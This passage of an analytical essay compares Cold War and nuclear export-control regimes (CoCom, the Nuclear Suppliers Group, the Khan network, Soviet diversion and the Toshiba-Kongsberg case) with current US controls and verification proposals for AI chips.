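Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, so each sale directly increases what they can build. They also doubt that China will stay dependent. Beijing can let in enough American chips to meet its immediate needs while steering other orders to domestic suppliers, and its treatment of the H20 suggests that it wants to.

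The 1970s sales give the opponents some support. Buyers of IBM mainframes depended on IBM for parts and engineers, so the United States could punish misuse after delivery. An AI chip, however, can run for years with little help from its maker. Nvidia could withhold software updates and future chips, but that is a weaker threat, especially against a buyer that already plans to replace Nvidia. The claim that sales give the United States lasting influence over Chinese AI is therefore much harder to defend than the argument about revenue, which does not depend on such leverage. The H20 charge shows that the sums are large.

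### Locating chips after delivery

In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom often failed because governments lost track of goods once they left the factory. They support Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird's proposal for a chip registry, which would record where exported AI chips are.

Inspectors would need to check that a registry is accurate, but they would not have to count every chip. If a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 5% of them elsewhere, an inspector who looks for 60 chosen at random from the registry has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This would require far less work than having engineers live at the site for three years, though the inspector would still need permission to enter.

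Location verification would avoid even that. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. Someone could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

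The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require this kind of check. As introduced, it would require companies, within 180 days of enactment, to start adding location verification to controlled chips before exporting them. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. Nvidia has preferred a voluntary approach and said in December 2025 that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install.

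Mandatory verification could also make American chips harder to sell. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20, they cited American calls for tracking features in advanced chips. Buyers who fear that a chip reports its location may also suspect that it has other hidden functions.

Location checks would be most useful against smuggling, because they reveal that a chip is somewhere it should not be. They cannot reveal who is using it, so a chip in a licensed data centre in Malaysia would pass every check even while a Chinese company rented it to train a model. IBM's monthly logs were at least meant to record how customers used their computers. The nearest modern equivalent would be customer and usage records from the companies that rent out computing power.

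## Supplying only under safeguards: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

When the United States let IBM and Control Data sell computers to communist countries, its officials negotiated inspections one sale at a time. In the nuclear trade, inspection is a standard condition. A member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) can sell a reactor to a country without nuclear weapons if the buyer promises not to make nuclear explosives and opens its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. This reverses the approach of CoCom, which began with an embargo and granted exceptions. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000), the NSG's own account, circulated by the IAEA, states that "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception". By then, almost all of its members' refusals had concerned countries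 whose nuclear programmes were closed to inspectors.

### How inspection became a condition of sale

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, set out the bargain behind this trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy. Members also agreed that they would export nuclear material, or equipment made for producing it, to such countries only under safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and record checks.

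The treaty did not list the equipment it covered, so in 1971 a committee of supplier governments under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger began to work this out. The Zangger Committee published a "trigger list" in 1974, named because selling any item on it triggers the demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty also had to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to impose the same terms on anyone it resold the goods to.

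India's test in May 1974 showed the limits of this approach. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, so it came without safeguards. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules linked to a treaty it considered discriminatory. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on newly opened British archives, traces the idea of a separate suppliers' group to a discussion that July between US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff.

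The seven original governments soon agreed on a list, but they could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspection. Under the 1978 guidelines, a country that imported a reactor had to let inspectors into that reactor but could build another and keep them out of it. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear sites. France refused, and its officials told the British that they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology.

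The Carter administration was more worried about reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and moved that question into a separate international study. France saw no need for more supplier meetings, and the full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years. The dispute over safeguards ended only when France decided to join the NPT in the early 1990s.

| Rules | Goods covered | What a buyer without nuclear weapons must open to inspectors |
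|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee, 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use | The nuclear activity that uses the imported goods, if the buyer is outside the NPT |
| NSG, 1978 | Similar goods, plus some technology | The nuclear activity that uses the imported goods |
| NSG trigger list since 1992 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | All its nuclear sites |
| NSG dual-use list since 1992 | Goods that also have non-nuclear uses | Only the nuclear site, if any, for which it imports the goods |

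In 1994 the members added a principle that, even when a buyer meets every formal condition, a government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Buyers of enrichment or reprocessing equipment must also give the IAEA wider access. But Reitmann points out that the NSG does not verify whether its own members apply the guidelines.

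### Buying parts instead of plants

The trigger list was best suited to stopping sales of complete nuclear plants. In 1977 France, under American pressure, told Pakistan it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. Pakistan was already pursuing enriched uranium as an alternative to plutonium.

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter uranium-235 partly separates from the rest. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so an enrichment plant connects many of them in a cascade. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, and returned to Pakistan to run its enrichment programme.

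Many of the parts he needed had ordinary uses. A centrifuge needs an inverter to control the frequency of its electricity supply, and factories use similar devices to run other machines. Stewart found that British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for enrichment. They did not agree to control the exports until October 1978, the year Pakistan first got centrifuges working. They then approached eleven other governments about doing the same.

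Stewart thinks that regular NSG meetings would probably have produced faster and more uniform controls on dual-use goods. This is plausible in general, but less so for Pakistan. British officials might have avoided the NSG even if it had been meeting, because the Soviet Union was a member and they feared that Moscow would exploit the issue for political gain.

Iraq, which belonged to the NPT, used imported dual-use goods to build its own versions of equipment on the trigger list. After its programme was discovered in 1991, a working group drafted the dual-use rules in four meetings over nine months. The resulting list had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. These goods require safeguards only at the nuclear site that will use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. A full-scope requirement would have made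 little sense for goods with civilian uses, such as a machine tool bound for a car factory.

### The Khan network

While governments were tightening these rules, Khan turned his purchasing network into a business. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) identifies Iran as his first major customer, in 1987. Iran received centrifuge designs and sample machines, and later two containers of older centrifuges that Pakistan no longer needed. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. North Korea was another customer.

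Libya placed the largest order, in the late 1990s, for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, enough to produce uranium for more than ten nuclear weapons a year. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the order required roughly a million parts. The network also promised Libya a factory to make more centrifuges and delivered drawings of almost all of a Chinese nuclear weapon.

Khan's partners spread the manufacturing across several countries. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, the Malaysian company SCOPE contracted to make 14 kinds of aluminium component, up to about 15% of the parts for Libya. Workshops in Turkey made motors and frequency converters. Most of the equipment for the Libyan factory came from Europe, particularly from or through Spain and Italy. Some of it was not on the dual-use list but was good enough because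 the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions.

Much of this equipment passed through Dubai. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the NSG, but Spain, Italy and Turkey were members, so adding members would not alone have stopped the trade.

Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing officers, eventually exposed it. The New York Times reporters Sanger and Bonner describe how the CIA penetrated the Malaysian factory and tracked a shipment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on the German-owned ship BBC China. In October 2003 the authorities diverted the ship to Taranto in Italy. A Malaysian police report, reproduced by Iran Watch, records the seizure of five containers holding parts in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. The shipment was the factory's fourth, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*.

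American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s. Albright and Hinderstein attribute the slow response partly to incomplete information and partly to Washington's other priorities in its relations with Pakistan.

A 2004 UN Security Council resolution required every country to have effective export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. Many countries now copy the NSG's lists without joining. Reitmann reports that some countries outside the group, with some of the world's largest shipping hubs, have become role models for enforcement.

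### How much time the controls cost

Nobody knows how quickly these programmes would have advanced if suppliers had sold freely. Some of the most specific estimates are old forecasts, which the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes. In 1964 Union Carbide, a contractor to the American nuclear programme, estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant:

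| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With such knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, with some imported equipment | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, keeping the know-how secret would delay a country with some industry by two or three years and would stop a country with none. But Union Carbide had given considerably shorter times for industrial countries four years earlier, so the estimates are rough.

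In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that foreign supply no longer matters much, because nearly all states can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without outside help or materials that governments can control. Kemp examined about twenty centrifuge programmes and found that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that better manufacturing tools removed the technical barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Domestic politics and bureaucracy held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on the reasons countries seek nuclear weapons, such as security threats and prestige.

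Union Carbide's experience partly supports Kemp. Starting in about 1960, a team of no more than 15 people built and ran a cascade within 15 months. However, the team had a proven design based on Soviet work and could draw on all of American industry.

Albright and Hinderstein give more weight to foreign supply. They judge that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help, and report that in 2006 its weapons programme still depended on imported spare parts and materials. Khan's designs let Iran skip many difficult steps in its research. Even so, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, in Physics Today, reports that the Iranian programme had been running in secret for more than 15 years by early 2003, when Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. Union Carbide had expected a non-industrial country with foreign help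 to need about nine years. Export controls, poor management and the need for secrecy may each explain part of the difference.

Libya provides more direct evidence that some parts were hard to get. By the end of 2003 it had many components and machine tools but could not assemble one complete centrifuge from its main order. It had received none of the rotor tubes, the fast-spinning central cylinders, which require a special high-strength steel. The network might have delivered them later.

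These cases do not refute Kemp, because a government that buys centrifuge parts may be able to make them but prefer to buy because it is quicker. But if buying is quicker, refusing to sell delays the buyer. Kemp also accepts that technical barriers add to the difficulties of countries that manage research badly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether controls can permanently keep a capable and determined country from getting the bomb, and on that question Kemp has the better case. For less capable countries, supply limits plausibly delay the bomb by years, although the evidence is too thin to say how many.

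Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) attributes the slowing spread of nuclear weapons to tighter supply. Seven states acquired them from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. Gheorghe argues that competing suppliers offer buyers easier terms, and that the superpowers began to restrain this competition in the 1970s. The timing fits, but more states were also joining the NPT in those years, and Gheorghe does not examine why countries want nuclear weapons. Falling demand may have contributed as much to the slowdown as tighter supply.

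### The exemption for India

In 2008 the NSG, at the initiative of the United States, exempted India from its full-scope safeguards requirement. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. In return, it agreed to follow the NSG guidelines, continue its moratorium on testing, separate its military and civilian facilities, and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.

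The exemption weakened the incentive behind the 1992 rule, under which a country had to give up nuclear weapons to get full access to nuclear trade, though supporters could argue that it let inspectors into sites they would not otherwise have seen. It also showed that a powerful enough member could win special terms for a country it wanted as a partner.

Russia and China had already stretched the group's exceptions. Members may supply a country without full-scope safeguards if a reactor needs the supplies to operate safely, or if they agreed to the sale before the 1992 decision. Russia used both exceptions to justify exports to India, and in 2004 China claimed that an earlier agreement covered its sale of reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the documents were not real supply contracts, but they had no way to block the sales.

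India and Pakistan both want to join the group. Some members think India's admission would strengthen the regime. Others reply that India already follows the guidelines and that admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT would contradict the group's principles. Because the NSG, like Wassenaar, works by consensus, membership would also give India a veto over later decisions, including any on Pakistan. Reitmann adds that growing tensions between members have led them to share less information about refused exports.

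### Whether the same conditions would suit AI chips

Chips are fairly easy to count, and even to locate, but checking what buyers do with them is much harder. Enriching uranium to weapons grade leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while training a dangerous AI model leaves no comparable trace on the processor. The owner can also copy the finished model elsewhere, so seizing the chips afterwards would not undo the harm.

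Nuclear inspectors also know what to look for, because the buyer has promised not to make explosives. Governments have not agreed on a forbidden use of AI chips that is nearly as clear. A ban on military use would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, and a limit on the computing power used in training would need frequent revision.

Gheorghe's theory implies that buyers get looser terms when many suppliers compete. Very few companies can now make advanced AI chips in quantity, so a handful of governments could set conditions for most of the world. But the original NSG included the Soviet Union, which shared the American interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China, by contrast, is both the main target of the chip controls and a growing chip producer. If it can export AI chips in large numbers, buyers that dislike American conditions will be able to buy from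 China instead.

Chips also lose their value much faster than nuclear goods. A stock of weapons-grade uranium remains dangerous for generations, and the basic centrifuge that concerns Kemp is a design from the 1960s. A smuggled AI chip falls behind the newest chips within a few years. Buyers who want to keep up must return for more, which gives suppliers regular chances to punish a breach. Reactor suppliers have similar leverage over customers who need fuel. But a buyer can do a great deal with a chip before it becomes obsolete, so checks would have to work quickly.

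The largest difference between nuclear and AI chip controls is that most countries accepted the nuclear bargain by joining the NPT, and received a recognised right to civilian technology in return. No treaty gives buyers of AI chips a comparable right or commits them to inspection. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that nuclear supply has helped to limit the spread of weapons, contrary to research that treats it mainly as a risk.

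### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide system of conditional chip supply. Mobile World Live's *US toughens up rules on AI chip exports* reports that 18 "trusted" countries would have had unlimited access, while most others would have faced caps. The basic allowance was roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country over about three years, and a government could double it by reaching a security agreement with Washington. Companies that met American security standards could apply for up to 320,000 chips over two years. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained subject to the stricter existing controls.

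CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the Framework's aim as keeping computing power "tethered to U.S. regulatory oversight" wherever companies installed it. This resembles safeguards, but the Framework also rationed chips, whereas the NSG has no mechanism to limit how much its members supply. Even a country with a perfect compliance record could reach its cap under the Framework. The Biden administration also said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which made it easier for buyers to suspect a commercial motive. Developing countries have long made a similar complaint about the NSG.

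Washington had written the terms alone, and many governments disliked them. *Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* (Boak and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the restrictions would affect 120 countries and could limit access for Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members close to Russia, to feel bitterly slighted. The Trump administration abandoned the Framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it, so the episode doesn't show whether buyers would have kept to the conditions.

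A version of the idea returned in early 2026. Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal* describes draft rules that would require foreign buyers to get approval from the US Commerce Department, with closer scrutiny of larger orders. The department withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

Proposals for a suppliers' group have come from outside government too. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that allies and some chip companies wanted a regime that would coordinate controls better and let firms plan their investments. Such a regime would improve cooperation among sellers but would not necessarily offer buyers anything in return. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is closer to the nuclear model. Member countries would regulate their own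 advanced AI and share the benefits with other countries, while export controls on chips would help keep outsiders from undercutting the agreement.

Such an arrangement would be easier to offer to countries like Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which want chips for new data centres, than to China, which resisted inspectors in the 1970s and is wary of tracking features today. The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers never accepted full-scope safeguards either. If a chip agreement gave the United States and China the same exemption, it could govern what other countries do with AI chips but would not restrain competition between the two.

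## How the Soviet bloc obtained controlled technology

Licence conditions and inspections bind only a buyer who applies for a licence. The Soviet Union also bought, copied and stole goods that CoCom's members would not have sold it. It organised this work much like the rest of its economy, with annual lists, budgets and reports. Western governments learned the details largely from one KGB officer, and what they then published supported their case for stricter controls.

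### From request to delivery

The Soviet leadership ran two programmes. One looked for single machines, samples and documents that weapons designers could copy or learn from. The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, managed this programme and included the ministers responsible for making weapons. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives the fullest public account of how a request moved through the system:

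1. Designers in one of 12 industries, such as aviation, electronics or shipbuilding, asked for a particular item.
2. The VPK put the request on a list, with a priority code and a maximum price. The code A-1, for example, marked something essential to a future weapon.
3. The VPK assigned the request to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe.
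4. The ministries that received the goods estimated how much time and money they had saved.
5. The VPK reported the totals to the country's leaders each year and sent copies to the collectors.

The Technical Center was the intermediary between collectors and ministries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* describes it as a clearing house inside the State Committee for Science and Technology. The committee also allocated scarce foreign currency for legal purchases. It turned to the intelligence services when it could not get something openly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

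In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The VPK budgeted up to 4.5 million rubles and assigned the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB to get it. They obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied the design, which reportedly saved several hundred person-years of work.

The KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Its operating arm was called Line X. The GRU was probably more productive than the KGB. For several weapons ministries, it filled two to ten times as many requests.

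| Item | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Money reserved for purchases | About 500 million rubles a year | Late 1970s and early 1980s |
| Requests issued | More than 3,500 a year | Early 1980s |
| Requests met, fully or partly | About a third each year | Early 1980s |
| Requests fully met | More than 3,500 in total | 1976–80 |
| Hardware obtained | More than 30,000 pieces, about half of them used in military projects | 1976–80 |
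| Documents obtained | More than 400,000, about a fifth of them used in military projects | 1976–80 |
| Savings in research costs, by Soviet estimates | 1.4 billion rubles | 1976–80 |

About 90% of the documents were unclassified, so export controls had no bearing on most of them. Soviet collectors ordered technical reports from the US Commerce Department, attended scientific conferences, and exploited official visits. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to see a small watch company on Long Island. He says that three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the visit, which left the Pentagon no time to object.

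Intelligence services were involved in about 90% of the acquisitions that the Soviets rated most significant, and about 70% of these were probably classified or under some form of government control.

The other programme bought manufacturing equipment in bulk. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran it with the intelligence services, mostly through private Western traders. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. In one year in the early 1970s, it obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add impurities to silicon to change its electrical properties. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions.

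These purchases complicate the Bucy Report's case for putting know-how ahead of products. Most VPK requests for "technology" were for hardware. Soviet designers wanted Western machines to copy, and factories wanted them to complete production lines. The 1985 paper therefore concluded that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the knowledge behind them. However, much of what the VPK requested seems to have been the "keystone" equipment that Bucy had wanted to control.

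### The Farewell documents

Much of this information came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T who evaluated the material its officers collected. Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, photographed and handed over about 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about them in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Soviet authorities later executed Vetrov.

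In the spring of 1982, the CIA gave Congress a public report on Soviet collection, later reprinted by the Congressional Research Service (1982). According to the report, the Soviets gave priority to weapons but also paid "major attention" to civilian industries that supported military production. The 1985 paper added the statistics. It appeared under the Defense Department's name, but the CIA probably prepared it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates (1985), the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that recipients might find "the graphics and style familiar".

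Almost everyone who handled the figures had a reason to want them high. Soviet collectors wanted credit for their work, and managers wanted to show that they had made good use of the technology. American defence officials wanted tighter controls and more money for weapons. The 1985 paper says that its savings figures "may be biased" and that Soviet managers tended to inflate them, but calls them conservative, partly because they left out capital costs.

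The counts of requests and deliveries are more believable than the savings figures, since the VPK needed the counts to run the programme, but they are still uncertain. Weiss writes that Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, while the 1985 paper says that all the collectors together met about a third each year. The two figures may cover different things, such as one service's tasks over a decade and the whole list in a single year.

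It is also unclear whether the VPK programme saved money. Over five years, the VPK would have reserved about 2.5 billion rubles for purchases, against reported savings of 1.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the reserve was a ceiling and the savings covered only some of the acquisitions. Saving time probably mattered more to the Soviets than saving money. They estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved five years in developing a new aircraft radar. But according to the 1985 paper, the basic time needed to field advanced Soviet weapons stayed about the same, so the main gain may have been better weapons rather than earlier ones.

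### Four routes around the controls

Diverters used front companies to hide the real customer from the manufacturer. Between 1977 and 1980 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German trader, used companies in California to buy American chipmaking equipment from manufacturers who believed they were selling to American customers. The equipment then went through West Germany to the Soviet bloc. Export licence officers had little chance of stopping such a scheme at the point of sale, because a sale within the United States needs no export licence. Galeev and Sastry count the case among the most serious diversions of the period, but note that it brought no strong policy response from Washington.

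Another method was to move goods through countries outside CoCom, or through several countries in turn, until the paperwork no longer showed where they had started. Richard Mueller, another West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in at least six countries. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment, which engineers could use to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines, and part of the shipment travelled through neutral Sweden. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of it on the way. Galeev and Sastry list this diversion as a direct boost to Soviet missile and aerospace design, but the seizures make that doubtful. Mueller did deliver at least several tens of millions of dollars' worth of computers and chipmaking equipment in earlier shipments between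 1978 and 1983.

East Germany used a state trading network, the Commercial Coordination division (KoKo), to obtain controlled technology. KoKo formally belonged to the foreign trade ministry, but its head, Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, was also an officer of the Stasi, the secret police. It earned Western currency outside the state plan and spent part of it on embargoed electronics. The 1985 paper ranks the East German intelligence service among the most successful in the bloc at acquiring controlled products. Western businesses and officials saw East Europeans as less of a threat than Soviet citizens, and some countries, including the United States, placed fewer limits on their travel. The Soviet Union often gave its allies economic concessions in return for their help in acquiring technology.

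A seller willing to lie could avoid all of this by describing a controlled machine as an uncontrolled one and shipping it openly, as the Japanese company Toshiba Machine did.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

John Walker, an American navy man who spied for the KGB, told the Soviets that the United States could track their submarines by the sound of their propellers. Part of that sound comes from cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles as the blades change the pressure of the water, and part comes from the blades cutting through the wake of the hull. Carefully shaped blades with smooth surfaces reduce both kinds of noise, but they are hard to make.

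Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, follows the deal from its start in 1980. A Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The parties signed five contracts in 1981:

- Tekmashimport bought four milling machines through the trading house C. Itoh, with five years of service and spare parts.
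- It also bought numerical controllers, the computers that guide the machines, from Kongsberg Trading, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms maker.
- Kongsberg agreed to supply the controllers to Toshiba Machine for installation.
- Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg each agreed to pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

The machines were MBP-110s. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives their total price as $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Its computer could control movement along nine axes at once, which let it cut the complicated curve of a blade smoothly.

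CoCom's rules allowed the sale of simple two-axis machines. Toshiba Machine therefore falsely told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a different model with two axes, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. To support this claim, according to the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company fitted a two-axis controller before shipment, planning from the start to convert the machines in the Soviet Union. The court found that Soviet officials had proposed the procedure. MITI certified that no licence was necessary.

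In 1983 the machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where Kongsberg's employees converted them. Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million in 1984, this time without Kongsberg. The company called them "drilling machines", according to The Christian Science Monitor, and MITI allowed their export too.

Some employees justified the sales by saying that other countries broke the rules too. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests and reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

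#### How it came out

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow, demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. The Tokyo court accepted that Kumagai had informed CoCom. It also found that the companies then agreed to destroy documents and submit a false report to MITI.

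The false report worked for about a year. A CIA officer's account, *The Toshiba Case* (1990), describes how American officials raised the matter with Japan in 1986 and again that December. Japan rejected the second approach, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan began one only after the American press reported the story in April, and it admitted the violation within a few months.

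#### The penalties

The Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year for later shipments of spare parts and software. Prosecutors could not bring charges for the sale of the machines themselves because the three-year time limit had passed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Japanese government also barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading and brought criminal charges against its manager.

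Both houses of the US Congress voted for sanctions in the summer of 1987, but in different forms. The Reagan administration opposed them, arguing that they would look like an attack on Japan and that the United States would gain more by helping the two governments improve their controls. Toshiba hired lobbyists to make the same case, which rested partly on the claim that the parent company had known nothing. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied this, and the dispute kept the issue before Congress for another year.

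The US trade act of August 1988 banned imports of products made by Toshiba Machine for three years. It also barred the US government from buying from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, according to a note to the US Code published by Justia. The act barred their two parent companies only from government contracts, with exceptions, according to the order that carried it out, reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*. Galeev and Sastry therefore overstate the sanctions when they write that the United States ended up "fully banning imports of Toshiba products". Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers, and estimates of its annual American sales at the time ranged from $2.3 billion to $4 billion.

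The act was harsher on future cases. Its general sanctions cover serious violations of CoCom's rules committed after 23 August 1988 and extend to the offending company's parent, according to Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012).

### Whether the machines quieted Soviet submarines

American officials made very large claims about the damage. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to restore its advantage. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10.

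There is some direct evidence that the shipyard used the machines for submarines. Employees who visited it reported seeing a "very twisted propeller", of a kind suited to quiet submarines, on one of the machines. But the Soviets had been trying to make their submarines quieter since before the sale. In the late 1970s Soviet collectors were already obtaining noise-analysis instruments, and the 1985 paper lists "submarine quieting" as the purpose of one of them. Wrubel reports that the newest attack submarines, which NATO called Mike, Sierra and Akula, were 100 times quieter than older ones, and treats this as an advance the Soviets made on their own.

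The dates support Wrubel. Soviet shipyards launched the first Mike and Sierra submarines in 1983, and only two of the big milling machines were in place by that December. The designers must have settled most of what made these boats quiet several years before then. Propellers are also only one source of noise, and better milling does not quiet engines or pumps. American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines, then concluded that the Soviets used those for aircraft carriers and the smaller five-axis ones for submarines.

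The officials who made the largest claims also had a budget to defend. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked intelligence on the case to argue for sharp increases in submarine spending. The Tokyo court saw no proof that the sale had harmed international security, though it had little expertise in judging military damage.

The Toshiba machines probably helped the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and in larger numbers. They did not start the quieting of its submarines, and the public evidence does not support a gain of seven to ten years. The French sales make that estimate even harder to defend, because the Soviets might have bought more machines elsewhere if Toshiba had refused.

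### Measures against diversion

The Farewell documents gave Western governments the names of Soviet collectors, and the governments acted on them. In 1983 alone, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials. Weiss credits the documents with the expulsion or exposure of about 200 intelligence officers and their sources, and says that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

The documents also contained Line X's shopping list. Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the agency supply some of the items itself, altered so that they would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines in a gas pipeline. Weiss helped design the operation and may overrate its results. Still, the plan was clever in one respect, because if the Soviets discovered it, they would have to doubt everything else they had obtained.

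Neutral countries had been among the easiest places to divert goods, and Wrubel names Sweden, Austria and Switzerland. Sweden's seizure of Mueller's computers showed that customs officers in these countries could intercept diverted goods. From 1985, under American law, Washington could offer a country outside CoCom the same easier licensing as members if it adopted comparable controls. The US Customs Service meanwhile ran Operation Exodus, a programme of searches and seizures at American ports.

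The Toshiba case led to changes in allied law. The National Academies noted that Japan's system had relied on firms to describe their exports honestly. After 1987 the Japanese government raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, lengthened the maximum trade ban from one year to three, and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed to extend its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten; an expired time limit had let the Japanese executives escape the main charge. Norway also proposed to hire about 50% more licensing staff, and planned to check companies at random and warn customs officers about shipments in advance.

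Nobody knows how much diversion these measures prevented. The 1985 paper cites the two-thirds of requests that went unfilled as a sign that Western controls and counterintelligence worked. But requests were growing by about 15% a year, which would also leave more of them unfilled. The reforms in Japan and Norway came only a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed, which left little time to judge them.

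### What it cost to buy this way

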